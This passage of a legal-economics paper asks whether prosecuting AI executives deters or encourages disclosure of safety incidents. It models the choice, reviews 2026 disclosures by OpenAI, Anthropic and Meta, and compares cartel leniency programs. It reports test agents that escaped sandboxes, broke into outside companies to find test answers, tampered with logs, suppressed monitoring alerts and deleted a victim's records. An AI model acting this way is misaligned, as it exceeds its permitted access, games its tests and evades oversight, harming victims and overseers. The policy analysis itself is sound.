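Without legal protection for disclosing, the turning point is a 40% chance that the incident will come to light. At 40%, the executive is equally likely to be convicted whether they disclose or stay silent, and the damage to reputation tips the decision toward silence. Above 40%, a harsh enough penalty leads the executive to disclose even without protection. Both rival hypotheses about prosecution can therefore be right, for incidents with different chances of coming to light.

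Even complete immunity may not persuade an executive to disclose. When L is 50 and the chance that the incident surfaces is 30%, the expected loss from hiding it is only 7.5, which is less than the 12 in reputation lost by disclosing. To change this executive's decision, a government would have to increase the expected loss from hiding, or make disclosure less embarrassing by keeping reports confidential.

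A separate crime of concealment would increase the expected loss from hiding an incident without changing the expected loss from disclosing it. Suppose an executive convicted of concealment loses M, again with a 50% chance of conviction if the incident surfaces. The expected loss from hiding is now 0.15L + 0.15M. Without protection, an executive whose L is 50 discloses once M exceeds about 97, but one whose L is 200 discloses only once M exceeds about 147. A legislature that raises the penalty for the safety failure must therefore also raise the penalty for hiding it, just to keep the disclosures it already gets.

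Protection helps the other firm, which gets a warning, but it also gives the executive less reason to prevent incidents. When L is 200, an unprotected executive hides an incident and loses 30 on average, while a protected executive discloses it and loses 16. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by setting the reduced penalty equal to the average loss from hiding. Real legislators don't know that figure and could easily give too much protection.

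*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) makes a similar objection to lowering penalties for companies that report themselves. It argues that where deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, these discounts can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable still. The argument applies most to a developer that skips safety work to release a model first, and less to an accident that the company gained nothing from and would have paid to avoid.

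### The company's interests and the executive's

The company's calculation is different. Suppose it would lose 100 if a hidden incident surfaced and 20 if it disclosed the incident. It would lose 30 on average by hiding it, so shareholders are better off by 10 if the company discloses. The unprotected executive, with L at 50, is better off by 14.5 if the company doesn't disclose. If that executive controls what the board hears, the company will probably stay silent.

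Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, note that firms end up covering their employees' expected liability for accidental harms, through higher pay or by reimbursing them afterwards. But in this example the company would not pay the executive enough to take the risk of disclosing, because disclosure is worth only 10 to the company, less than the executive would demand. Many people would also refuse to go to prison at any price, and a board cannot offer to pay for disclosure of an incident it doesn't know about.

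Arlen and Kraakman assume for most of their analysis that a firm's enforcement policies maximize its profits. They concede that managers of public companies bear much of the cost of preventing and policing misconduct but do not directly bear the firm's liability for it. They think this makes every kind of corporate liability less effective without changing which kind is best. They propose a second set of incentives aimed at individuals, such as liability for supervisors or bounties for employees who report wrongdoing. This is reasonable when the wrongdoer is a broker or a plant manager whom the firm would readily report, but less reassuring when the person at risk is the chief executive, who decides what the firm does.

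Pay can bring executives' interests closer to the company's. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* points out that American chief executives hold a lot of stock and options, so a penalty on the company also makes them poorer. The article finds that a moderate reduction in a company's sanctions for self-reporting deters corporate crime less than either a small or a large one. Admati and colleagues are more pessimistic about pay and conclude that managers' contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and the managers.

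*Battle for Our Souls* (2023) argues that the best deterrence needs individual liability together with corporate liability that removes the profit from misconduct and induces companies to detect it, report it and cooperate. The two kinds of liability support each other because governments can punish a person only so much. Arlen (2012) reasons in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that deterrence therefore requires a higher chance of detection, which companies can supply by monitoring their staff and reporting what they find. To convict an AI executive, a prosecutor is likely to need the company's logs and help from its engineers.

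### Tests nobody runs and records nobody keeps

In Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, the offender already knows about the offense. But at an AI company, someone has to run the test, read the logs and tell a manager before the company has anything to disclose, and fear of prosecution can interfere with each of those steps.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that when a company is liable for whatever its employees do, monitoring them has two opposing effects. It deters some wrongdoing, which reduces the company's liability, but it also makes the government more likely to find out about the wrongdoing that still happens. If the second effect is larger, monitoring costs the company more than it saves.

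Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a firm in which five employees commit wrongs if nobody monitors them. The government has a one in five chance of detecting each wrong, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit wrongs, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm will not monitor however large the fine is, because a larger fine raises the expected penalty in the same proportion with or without monitoring. Society loses, since monitoring would have prevented two of the five wrongs.

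If monitoring instead prevented four of the five wrongs, the firm would expect to pay only half a fine, and a large enough fine would make monitoring worthwhile. Arlen's result can therefore occur, but it doesn't always hold. Likewise, a frontier developer has a good reason to test if it can fix most of the problems its tests uncover, but it has a reason to avoid testing if the tests mostly reveal dangers it cannot remove.

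Arlen and Kraakman would deal with this by imposing a high penalty and reducing it for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that has already found a wrong will report it only if

g × F(high) ≥ F(reduced),

where g is the chance that the government would find the wrong without the firm's help. In their example g is 80% and the reduced fine is twice the harm, so the high fine must be at least two and a half times the harm. If g were only 30%, it would have to be nearly seven times the harm. They also warn against making the discount all or nothing. A firm that expects to lose it for one lapse, such as poor monitoring, may give up on its other duties too. They prefer separate credit for monitoring and for reporting where that risk is serious.

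They are skeptical of use immunity for companies. In theory, it lets a firm investigate without increasing its own liability. But they write that it "strains credulity" to expect a firm to report misconduct believing that the authorities will ignore what they have just learned and rebuild the case from independent evidence. An AI executive may similarly doubt a promise that prosecutors will not use a report to find the logs. The 2% chance of conviction in the worked example assumes that the executive trusts this promise.

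Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, assume that nobody at the firm knows about the harm until the firm pays for an investigation, and that the firm cannot fix the harm before then. Investigating also makes the government more likely to discover whatever the firm leaves unfixed, for instance through a document or a whistleblower. After an internal review at the brewer Coors found illegal emissions from spilled beer, Colorado sought more than $1 million in fines over a violation it would not otherwise have known about.

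If fines depend only on the harm, the firm investigates too little for two reasons. First, it may find a problem that would cost more to fix than the harm it causes, and then the investigation has only increased its chance of a fine. Second, when it finds a problem worth fixing, it saves the fine it would have risked by remaining ignorant, but because that fine was unlikely, the firm saves less than the harm society avoids.

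Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine firms less if they have investigated, whether or not they fix or disclose what they find. Regulators usually can't see how hard a firm looked, but they know how they caught it. In one example, the government detects a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. When it detects one, it finds an incriminating document in 70% of cases if the firm investigated and 20% if it didn't. A fine of four-thirds of the harm when there is a document, and eight times the harm when there isn't, makes the expected fine equal to the harm in both cases, so investigating no longer increases it. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation only works with four-thirds.)

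Criminal law usually punishes a firm more severely for knowing about a harm and failing to fix it than for never finding out, as Pfaff and Sanchirico observe. Prosecutors hope to find incriminating memos, and no one reduces the charge because a memo proves that the company was looking for problems. If a crime depends on what an AI executive knew, learning about some safety problems increases the executive's legal risk.

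In the worked example, suppose that a full written account raises the chance of conviction from 50% to 70% if a hidden incident surfaces. For an executive who intends to hide the incident, the account adds 0.06L to the expected penalty, which is 3 when L is 50 and 12 when L is 200. A harsher penalty therefore gives that executive more reason to ask engineers for a phone call instead of a memo. An executive who has protection and plans to disclose has much less to fear from the memo.

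This effect may be limited at AI companies because they test models partly to sell them, California law already requires some risk assessments, and good records can help the defense, as Ballard Spahr's advice assumes. Fear is more likely to discourage optional work, such as finding out how a model escaped or writing up a near miss that nobody else saw.

Penalties severe enough to destroy a company may make the problem worse. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage monitoring within them, contrary to the common assumption that the threat of going out of business keeps such firms careful. AI developers are not accounting partnerships, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be wary of the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill.

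Arlen nonetheless strongly favors keeping corporate criminal liability and supports prosecuting responsible corporate officers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

### Employees who report first

The executive is rarely the only person who knows about an incident. Suppose that five engineers saw the logs, and each has a 10% chance of telling someone outside the company. If they decide independently, the chance that the incident surfaces rises from 30% to about 59%. That is above the 40% turning point, so even an unprotected executive would disclose if L were greater than about 129. In practice the engineers would talk to each other, which could lead all or none of them to report.

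Protecting employees who report incidents may therefore produce more disclosure than lengthening executives' sentences, and at less expense. This protection also gives an executive a reason to report quickly if the law rewards only the first person to come forward, as leniency programs for cartels often do. But an executive can respond by telling fewer people about an incident. An engineer who helped set up the test may also fear prosecution, so a criminal law that covers junior staff could deter the people most likely to report their bosses.

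### Offenses that are hard to interpret

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who reports a crime exchanges an uncertain penalty for a certain one. An AI executive who reports an incident still faces an uncertain penalty, because the report establishes what happened, but the reach of the hacking law is still too unclear to show whether the incident was a crime.

When L is 200 in the worked example, the executive discloses only if the chance of conviction afterwards is below 9%. Suppose a lawyer estimates that chance at between zero and 15%. An executive who uses the midpoint will disclose, because the average cost of disclosing is 27 and hiding costs 30. One who plans for the worst will put the cost of disclosing at 42 and keep quiet. The same legal uncertainty applies if a hidden incident surfaces later, but the incident may never surface, so a cautious executive can easily give more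 weight to the risk that starts with disclosure.

A model built on self-interest also leaves out conscience. *Battle for Our Souls* draws on psychological evidence that people care about others, make most decisions by intuition, and respond to a law's condemnation as well as its penalties. Some executives would warn the other firm because they think it is right. A criminal law might strengthen that sense of duty, or it might lead them to treat disclosure as a legal question instead of a moral one.

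### Predictions for other fields

Cartels, pollution, medicine and aviation combine penalties and protection in different ways, so they can test these arguments:

- Where hidden wrongs seldom surface and reporters get no protection, harsher penalties should not increase reporting and may reduce it. If nurses and doctors report more errors after prosecutions of their colleagues, this prediction is wrong.
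- Where the law gives reporters dependable protection, harsher penalties for everyone else should increase reporting. Cartels are a good test, because members can face severe punishment and the first to confess can escape it.
- Protection should achieve little by itself if silence is safe and reporting is embarrassing. Pilots might still report in large numbers if their reports are confidential enough to cost them almost nothing.
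- A discount that covers the company but not its managers should work better for wrongs by junior staff than for wrongs by the people who run the company.
- Protecting reports alone should do little for internal investigations if prosecutors can still obtain the company's records. Laws on environmental audits vary in what they protect, which makes it possible to compare them.
- A crime of failing to report should bring out incidents that somebody else was likely to discover, and have much less effect on those that only the offender knows about.
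- If an offense is vague, one well-publicized prosecution should reduce reporting even when convictions remain rare.

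## The voluntary disclosures of 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Between July 21 and August 5, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. Their executives faced a choice much like the one in the worked example. They had some reason to worry about prosecution, since lawyers could argue that the federal hacking law applied, and President Trump had told the Justice Department in June to prioritize hacking cases involving AI. All three companies disclosed the break-ins despite this risk, but how much that proves depends on what each stood to lose by keeping quiet.

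### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents, models set to work through long tasks on their own, left a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the hacking test they were taking. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

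Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, but the company did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

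On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their research systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

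By then, staying silent was very unlikely to work, because the victim held evidence pointing to OpenAI and the FBI already had a complaint. In the worked example, when a hidden incident has a 90% chance of surfacing, even an executive with no legal protection discloses unless the penalty is fairly small. Both rival hypotheses predict what OpenAI did, so its announcement is not evidence for one over the other. The open criminal complaint did not delay the public admission by more than about a day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, may have made the admission less dangerous by saying that he saw no malicious intent.

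OpenAI's conduct before there was a public victim is more informative. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that agents had reached the internet without permission by May 26 and that an internal team had seen some of this activity in late May. The technical report adds that agents used exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users that month. Monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. After the first alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

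OpenAI told a software supplier about a flaw on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Its July 21 announcement did not mention these earlier episodes. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. That is plausible, and it would make the omission a failure to pass on bad news rather than a decision to conceal it. Nothing public suggests that anyone held back for fear of prosecution. But if the explanation is true, the company's leaders had little to disclose until an outsider was attacked, and a law that punishes executives for what they know would not encourage them to find out sooner.

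OpenAI was also slow to say who else had been affected. On July 28 it acknowledged that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services, without naming any of them. The same day, an executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had exploited a customer's code on its platform (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). OpenAI's August report names Modal but calls another company "Organization 1". Some victims may prefer to stay anonymous, so withholding names isn't necessarily evasive.

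### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reading test records on July 23 and stopped all hacking tests that day. By July 24 they had found three intrusions, the earliest from April. They notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

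In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence against a chilling effect, because no victim had complained and the company had to search for the incidents itself. An executive mainly worried about prosecution would have been reluctant to order the search, let alone publish the results within a week.

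Still, there was some chance of discovery. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, so employees at two companies could have talked. The registry's security systems had already removed the malicious package, and OpenAI's announcement had given many people a reason to look for other cases. In the worked example, if ten engineers might talk instead of five, the chance of exposure would be about 76%, high enough that even an unprotected executive might disclose.

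Anthropic also risked unusually little by disclosing. OpenAI had just admitted something worse, and Anthropic ended its post by contrasting the two cases, noting that it had found the incidents itself and that its models had used an internet connection somebody had left open by mistake. That mistake also made Anthropic harder to prosecute than OpenAI under the hacking law. Anthropic had a political reason to publish too. On July 28 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined more than 1,100 AI company employees in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, and examples of models breaking into real companies strengthened the case for that effort.

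These advantages do not fully explain the disclosures, but they are a reason to expect less of executives at other companies in less comfortable circumstances.

The risk of prosecution they faced in July 2026 was also low. Prosecutors had apparently never charged an AI executive over a model's intrusion, and Cohen and colleagues did not publish their argument about the hacking law until August. Anthropic's disclosure therefore shows that a remote threat of prosecution doesn't stop every company from disclosing. It is much weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a law that names executives and carries a 20-year sentence.

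Anthropic later disclosed more incidents and details, some of them worse than those it had first reported. In August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch included a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also disclosed that one model had deleted a victim's records, which it had not mentioned in its July post.

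Anthropic also revised its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning and "recklessness". That word also matters under the hacking law, and although a court would ask about Anthropic's people rather than its models, a cautious criminal lawyer would probably have removed it. Anthropic said its first account was overconfident partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A company that expected prosecutors to compare its first statement with its last would have a good reason to wait.

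### Meta's short statement

Meta confirmed its incident only after a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same firm that had worked with Anthropic, and said the model had exploited a vulnerability "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

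The statement did not identify the victim, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called it "very brief and vague". *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. Meta does not appear to have published one by early December.

Meta may have hoped nobody would find out, or the story may have appeared while it was still investigating. Anthropic had urged other developers to review their tests only six days earlier. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when it had detected the intrusion, when it had told the victim, and whether it had failed to disclose any earlier ones. Without those answers, Meta's case fits either hypothesis. It does support the earlier argument about employees, since people with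 inside knowledge revealed the incident before any regulator did.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public knew beforehand | An unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Nothing | A news report had described the intrusion |
| First statement | July 21 | July 30 | August 5 |
| Fuller account | August 26 | After August 31 | None apparent by early December |

### Whether state law required a report

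These disclosures are useful evidence only if the companies had a choice. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued in July that OpenAI arguably did. The Hugging Face intrusion caused nothing like the harm that three of the state laws' four categories require. That leaves the clause on deception, which has three parts:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions to obtain stolen answers, but they might simply have used every means available, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
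- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior.** Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest condition to meet. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and nearly every improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk.

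The case on the first part is stronger since OpenAI reported in August that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, and wrote explicitly about the deception in their reasoning. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which a regulator could cite on the third part. A company that describes an incident frankly may therefore help prove that it had a duty to report it, and perhaps that it missed the deadline.

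The same analysis suggests that Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent, at least under state law. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal evidence of their actions, so the first condition of the deception clause would probably not be met. European rules might have required some notice, but not a public post.

Arnold and Llerena object that, under this definition, the law requires a report only if a model was deceptive and the incident points to greater danger. Officials need a report to work out whether those conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena would require a report for either loss of control or deception alone, and also for unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures.

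### What disclosure brought

Six days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had used exposed credentials on other services, 15 state attorneys general repeated the admission in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve every document about such cases, along with all records of its internal review and of any earlier intrusion, and warned that a court could penalize it for losing them. The letter makes it riskier for OpenAI to destroy existing records, but it also gives engineers more reason to hesitate before creating new ones.

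The attorneys general said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They told the company to stop the hacking tests until it could show it could run them safely, and to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing. Three weeks later Alabama, one of the signatories, issued its subpoena. OpenAI responded that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*).

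In early September, the report's findings led to another inquiry, this one by Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew about the agents' behavior, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He sent 16 questions. He also said that outside investigators had received too little information, CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

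Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime" and asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). An executive would want a lawyer's advice before answering that request.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls its practices a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up its profits from those practices. Bonta also cites later disclosures, including OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that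 every major AI lab has identified. The case is civil, and nobody has announced criminal charges against an executive over any of the intrusions.

Arnold and Llerena had predicted that companies offering information voluntarily would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience seems to support this, but its incident was also the most serious, so it would have attracted scrutiny anyway. Anthropic and Meta make a fairer comparison, because both blamed their incidents on mistakes in Irregular's test environments. Anthropic published far more than Meta, but both received demands from Congress, and California sued neither in November. This limited evidence suggests that Anthropic faced few additional consequences for disclosing more than Meta.

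### Whether companies now disclose more or less

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more detail about incidents that were already public. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behavior. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. It has also promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what it will report and when.

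Both companies have been much less open about how many other incidents there were. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked how often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had not answered. He added that OpenAI had given the outside investigators only six days of supervised access and had not let them examine events before June 26 or after July 13. Anthropic did not answer the question about numbers either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Congressman Greg Casar, 2026).

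California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Many of the 80 incidents may have been trivial, but the figure suggests that OpenAI's public accounts cover a small part of what it has seen, and that an official with legal powers could learn something that members of Congress could not learn by asking.

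One would expect this pattern of detailed reports on known incidents and silence about the rest from a company managing its legal risk. Civil liability could explain it as well as fear of prison. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced lawsuits in several states. Companies may also withhold details to protect trade secrets and victims' privacy, or to avoid revealing software flaws that attackers could still use.

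Leaks and outside research have revealed some of what the disclosures left out. Nolan reported that people familiar with OpenAI's tests had told Reuters that an agent left notes on how to get round the company's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in at least one other case. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. It also describes researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and cut off the agents' access without telling anybody.

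In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations told senators that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. The groups cited multiple whistleblower accounts without describing them. None of the accounts described here mentions an executive who kept an incident quiet for fear of prosecution. That is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because an executive's conversation with a lawyer is the part of the story least likely to leak.

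Anthropic's search gives a rare hint of how often such incidents would come to light on their own. At least two of the victims it identified had noticed nothing, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, caught its intruders within days. Four or five cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a quiet intrusion into a less watchful company could easily stay hidden unless an employee spoke up. A harsher penalty without protection is most likely to encourage silence about incidents of this kind.

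Nobody can count the incidents that remain secret or the searches that companies decided not to make. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no intrusions, may never have looked for any, or may have found one and kept it secret on its lawyer's advice.

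## Leniency for cartels and for other corporate crime

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market. Under American law, the people behind a cartel face up to 10 years in prison, but the first member to confess goes free. Cartels therefore offer a way to test the prediction that harsher penalties lead to more disclosure when people who come forward are reliably protected.

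### The American leniency program

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division adopted its first leniency policy in 1978. Klawiter (2019), in *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy*, traces it to a leading antitrust lawyer who offered the division substantial evidence of a cartel it knew nothing about. Scott Hammond, the division's director of criminal enforcement, said in a 2004 speech, *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, that the old policy had attracted one application a year and had exposed no international cartels.

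In August 1993, the division made leniency automatic for a company that met its conditions and reported before an investigation began, according to Robins Kaplan's *The Antitrust Division's Amnesty Program*. The new policy also protected the officers, directors and employees who came forward with the company. Only one company per cartel could qualify, and Hammond said that some companies had missed out by hours.

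A policy for individuals followed in 1994. An employee who reports a cartel before the Antitrust Division hears of it from anyone else can avoid prosecution even if the employer stays silent. Individuals apply less often than companies, but the Department of Justice says the policy's main purpose is to create a race to report between a whistleblowing employee and a reluctant company.

Hammond gave the example of a secretary who tells the company's general counsel that she has been faxing draft price sheets to a competitor for her boss. The company's leaders had no part in this and would happily fire the boss. But if they wait, the boss or the secretary may confess first, and then the company cannot get leniency. The threat of prison for one manager can therefore push the company to confess.

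In 2004, Congress raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten and reduced what a leniency applicant could owe in civil damages. Victims of a cartel can normally sue for three times their losses and collect the full amount from any one member. An applicant that cooperates with the victims now owes only the actual damage its own conduct caused.

Since April 2022, a company has also had to report promptly after discovering the crime to qualify for leniency. Jonathan Kanter, who then led the division, warned of "severe consequences" for companies that "sit on their hands," according to Crowell & Moring's *More Boxes to Check for Leniency Applicants* (2022). The requirement discourages a company from keeping quiet until a rival seems about to confess. But a company that has already waited too long has little reason to confess, which is the problem Arlen and Kraakman described with all-or-nothing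 discounts.

The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy and Procedures* (2022) explains how a company applies for leniency. The company first asks for a "marker," which holds its place in line while it investigates. To get one, it must give its name and industry and say that it has found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation. It then receives a conditional promise of leniency, which normally becomes final after prosecutors deal with the other cartel members. Throughout, the company must cooperate fully, do its best to compensate victims, and improve its compliance program.

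Leniency can stay conditional for years, so it is only useful if prosecutors honor it. As of 2011, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had revoked leniency once, accusing the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen of continuing its illegal conduct and failing to cooperate fully. The division indicted the company and two executives, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2007 after finding that Stolt-Nielsen had kept its side of the agreement.

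### Whether protection brought more confessions

Hammond reported that the application rate had risen nearly twentyfold since 1993, but he was speaking when applications were at a peak. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the division received about 11 applications a year from fiscal year 1998 to 2002 and 25 a year from 2003 to 2005. Even 11 a year is far more than the earlier rate of one, and longer prison terms cannot explain the increase, because the maximum sentence stayed at three years from 1990 to 2004.

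The increase may not be entirely due to the new protections. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD, points out that the United States was also stepping up criminal enforcement against cartels around that time. Companies may have been more afraid of getting caught.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses 20 years of American cartel charges to examine whether the new policy also reduced the number of cartels. If leniency makes cartels easier to catch, discoveries should rise at first. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall, because there are fewer left to find. Discoveries followed this pattern, jumping immediately after the 1993 change and then quickly falling back. Lapenta reports that the jump remained after Miller allowed for the division's budget, the fines it imposed,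 and the tendency of its caseload to rise when the economy weakens.

The jump is more convincing than the later fall, and more relevant to disclosure. The fall is harder to interpret because Miller had to infer the number of hidden cartels from those the division caught. The weakest cartels may have confessed first while the stronger ones carried on. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency program made collusion harder, but the data ended in 2003 and largely missed the effects of an important 2002 revision.

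In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that would stay hidden in a real market. Participants play companies that set prices and can collude or report one another. Leniency generally reduced the number of cartels that formed in experiments by Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), Bigoni and colleagues (2012) and others. In some experiments, the cartels that did form charged higher prices, perhaps because only groups with a lot of mutual trust still dared to collude. These results support the idea that a chance to confess makes conspirators distrust each other, although the participants did not risk prison.

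### Whether longer sentences brought more

The 2004 law is a rough test of what happens when penalties rise for people who already have good protection. GAO compared the six fiscal years before the law with the six after, leaving out 2004.

| | 1998–2003 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency applications | 78 | 81 |
| Successful applications | 54 | 56 |
| Successful applications about cartels unknown to the division | 17 | 33 |
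| Share of defendants sentenced to jail | 44% | 74% |

Executives faced a much greater risk of jail after 2004, and the median sentence rose by about 86%, but the number of leniency applications hardly changed. This counts against the view that harsher penalties keep bringing in more confessions. One explanation is that three years in prison was already enough. In the worked example, a protected executive discloses once the penalty passes a certain level, and raising it further makes no difference.

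The near doubling of reports about unknown cartels is more encouraging, because the division might otherwise never have heard of them. However, that row excludes companies that were already under investigation over a different cartel. With them included, reports of unknown cartels rose by roughly half, from about 27 to 41. The law's relief from civil damages could have contributed to the increase, as could new leniency programs abroad that encouraged companies to confess in several countries at once. Longer sentences may also have deterred some cartels, leaving fewer to report. GAO concluded that it could not isolate the law's effect.

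GAO also interviewed defense lawyers for 18 companies that had successfully applied for leniency. The lawyers all said that the threat of jail or corporate fines had mattered more than civil damages. This testimony is useful, but it covers only companies that decided to confess. Lawyers for companies that found a cartel and kept quiet might have described the fear of prison differently.

Evidence from other countries is less favorable to prison. Australia introduced jail sentences for cartel offenses in 2009, and its competition authority received fewer leniency applications over the next four years. Lapenta thinks greater stability among existing cartels is a more likely explanation than a drop in their number. Members who risk prison may watch one another more closely and punish anyone who seems likely to defect. In a British study, lawyers reported "a real concern" that the criminal offense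 was discouraging companies from applying. Neither finding is strong, since one covers a single country for four years and the other relies on lawyers' impressions.

The European Commission cannot imprison anyone, yet it received an average of more than 20 immunity applications a year between 2002 and 2012, according to Linklaters' *The European Commission pleads for leniency, but does it convince potential applicants?* The American program received about 13 a year in the six years before the United States raised its maximum sentence. The comparison is imperfect because many cartels were international, so some executives who confessed in Brussels may have feared prison in the United States. But it suggests that large fines can prompt many confessions.

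Hammond accepted that a leniency program could work without criminal penalties if the fines were severe enough, but he insisted that, all else being equal, it would never work as well as one backed by prison. His best evidence was that some cartels in Europe and Asia had stayed out of the American market, even where it was potentially the most profitable, because their members feared jail there. This is good evidence that prison deters cartels, but it doesn't show that prison makes anyone confess.

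### Falling applications and the risk of lawsuits

In OECD countries, leniency applications fell from 432 in 2015 to 163 in 2020, Linklaters reports. The European Commission received 46 in 2014 but only 18 in 2017, according to Shearman & Sterling. Applications have since partly recovered. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, although a later OECD report, which leaves out American applications, shows a 20% fall in 2024.

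Many lawyers blame private lawsuits for discouraging companies from applying for leniency. Leniency protects a company from the regulator's fine, but its customers can still sue for what the cartel cost them. The first company to confess is also easier to sue because it rarely appeals against the regulator's decision, so the decision becomes final against it while the other members are still fighting theirs. In 2021, Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner responsible for competition, said that growing damages claims might be deterring applicants.

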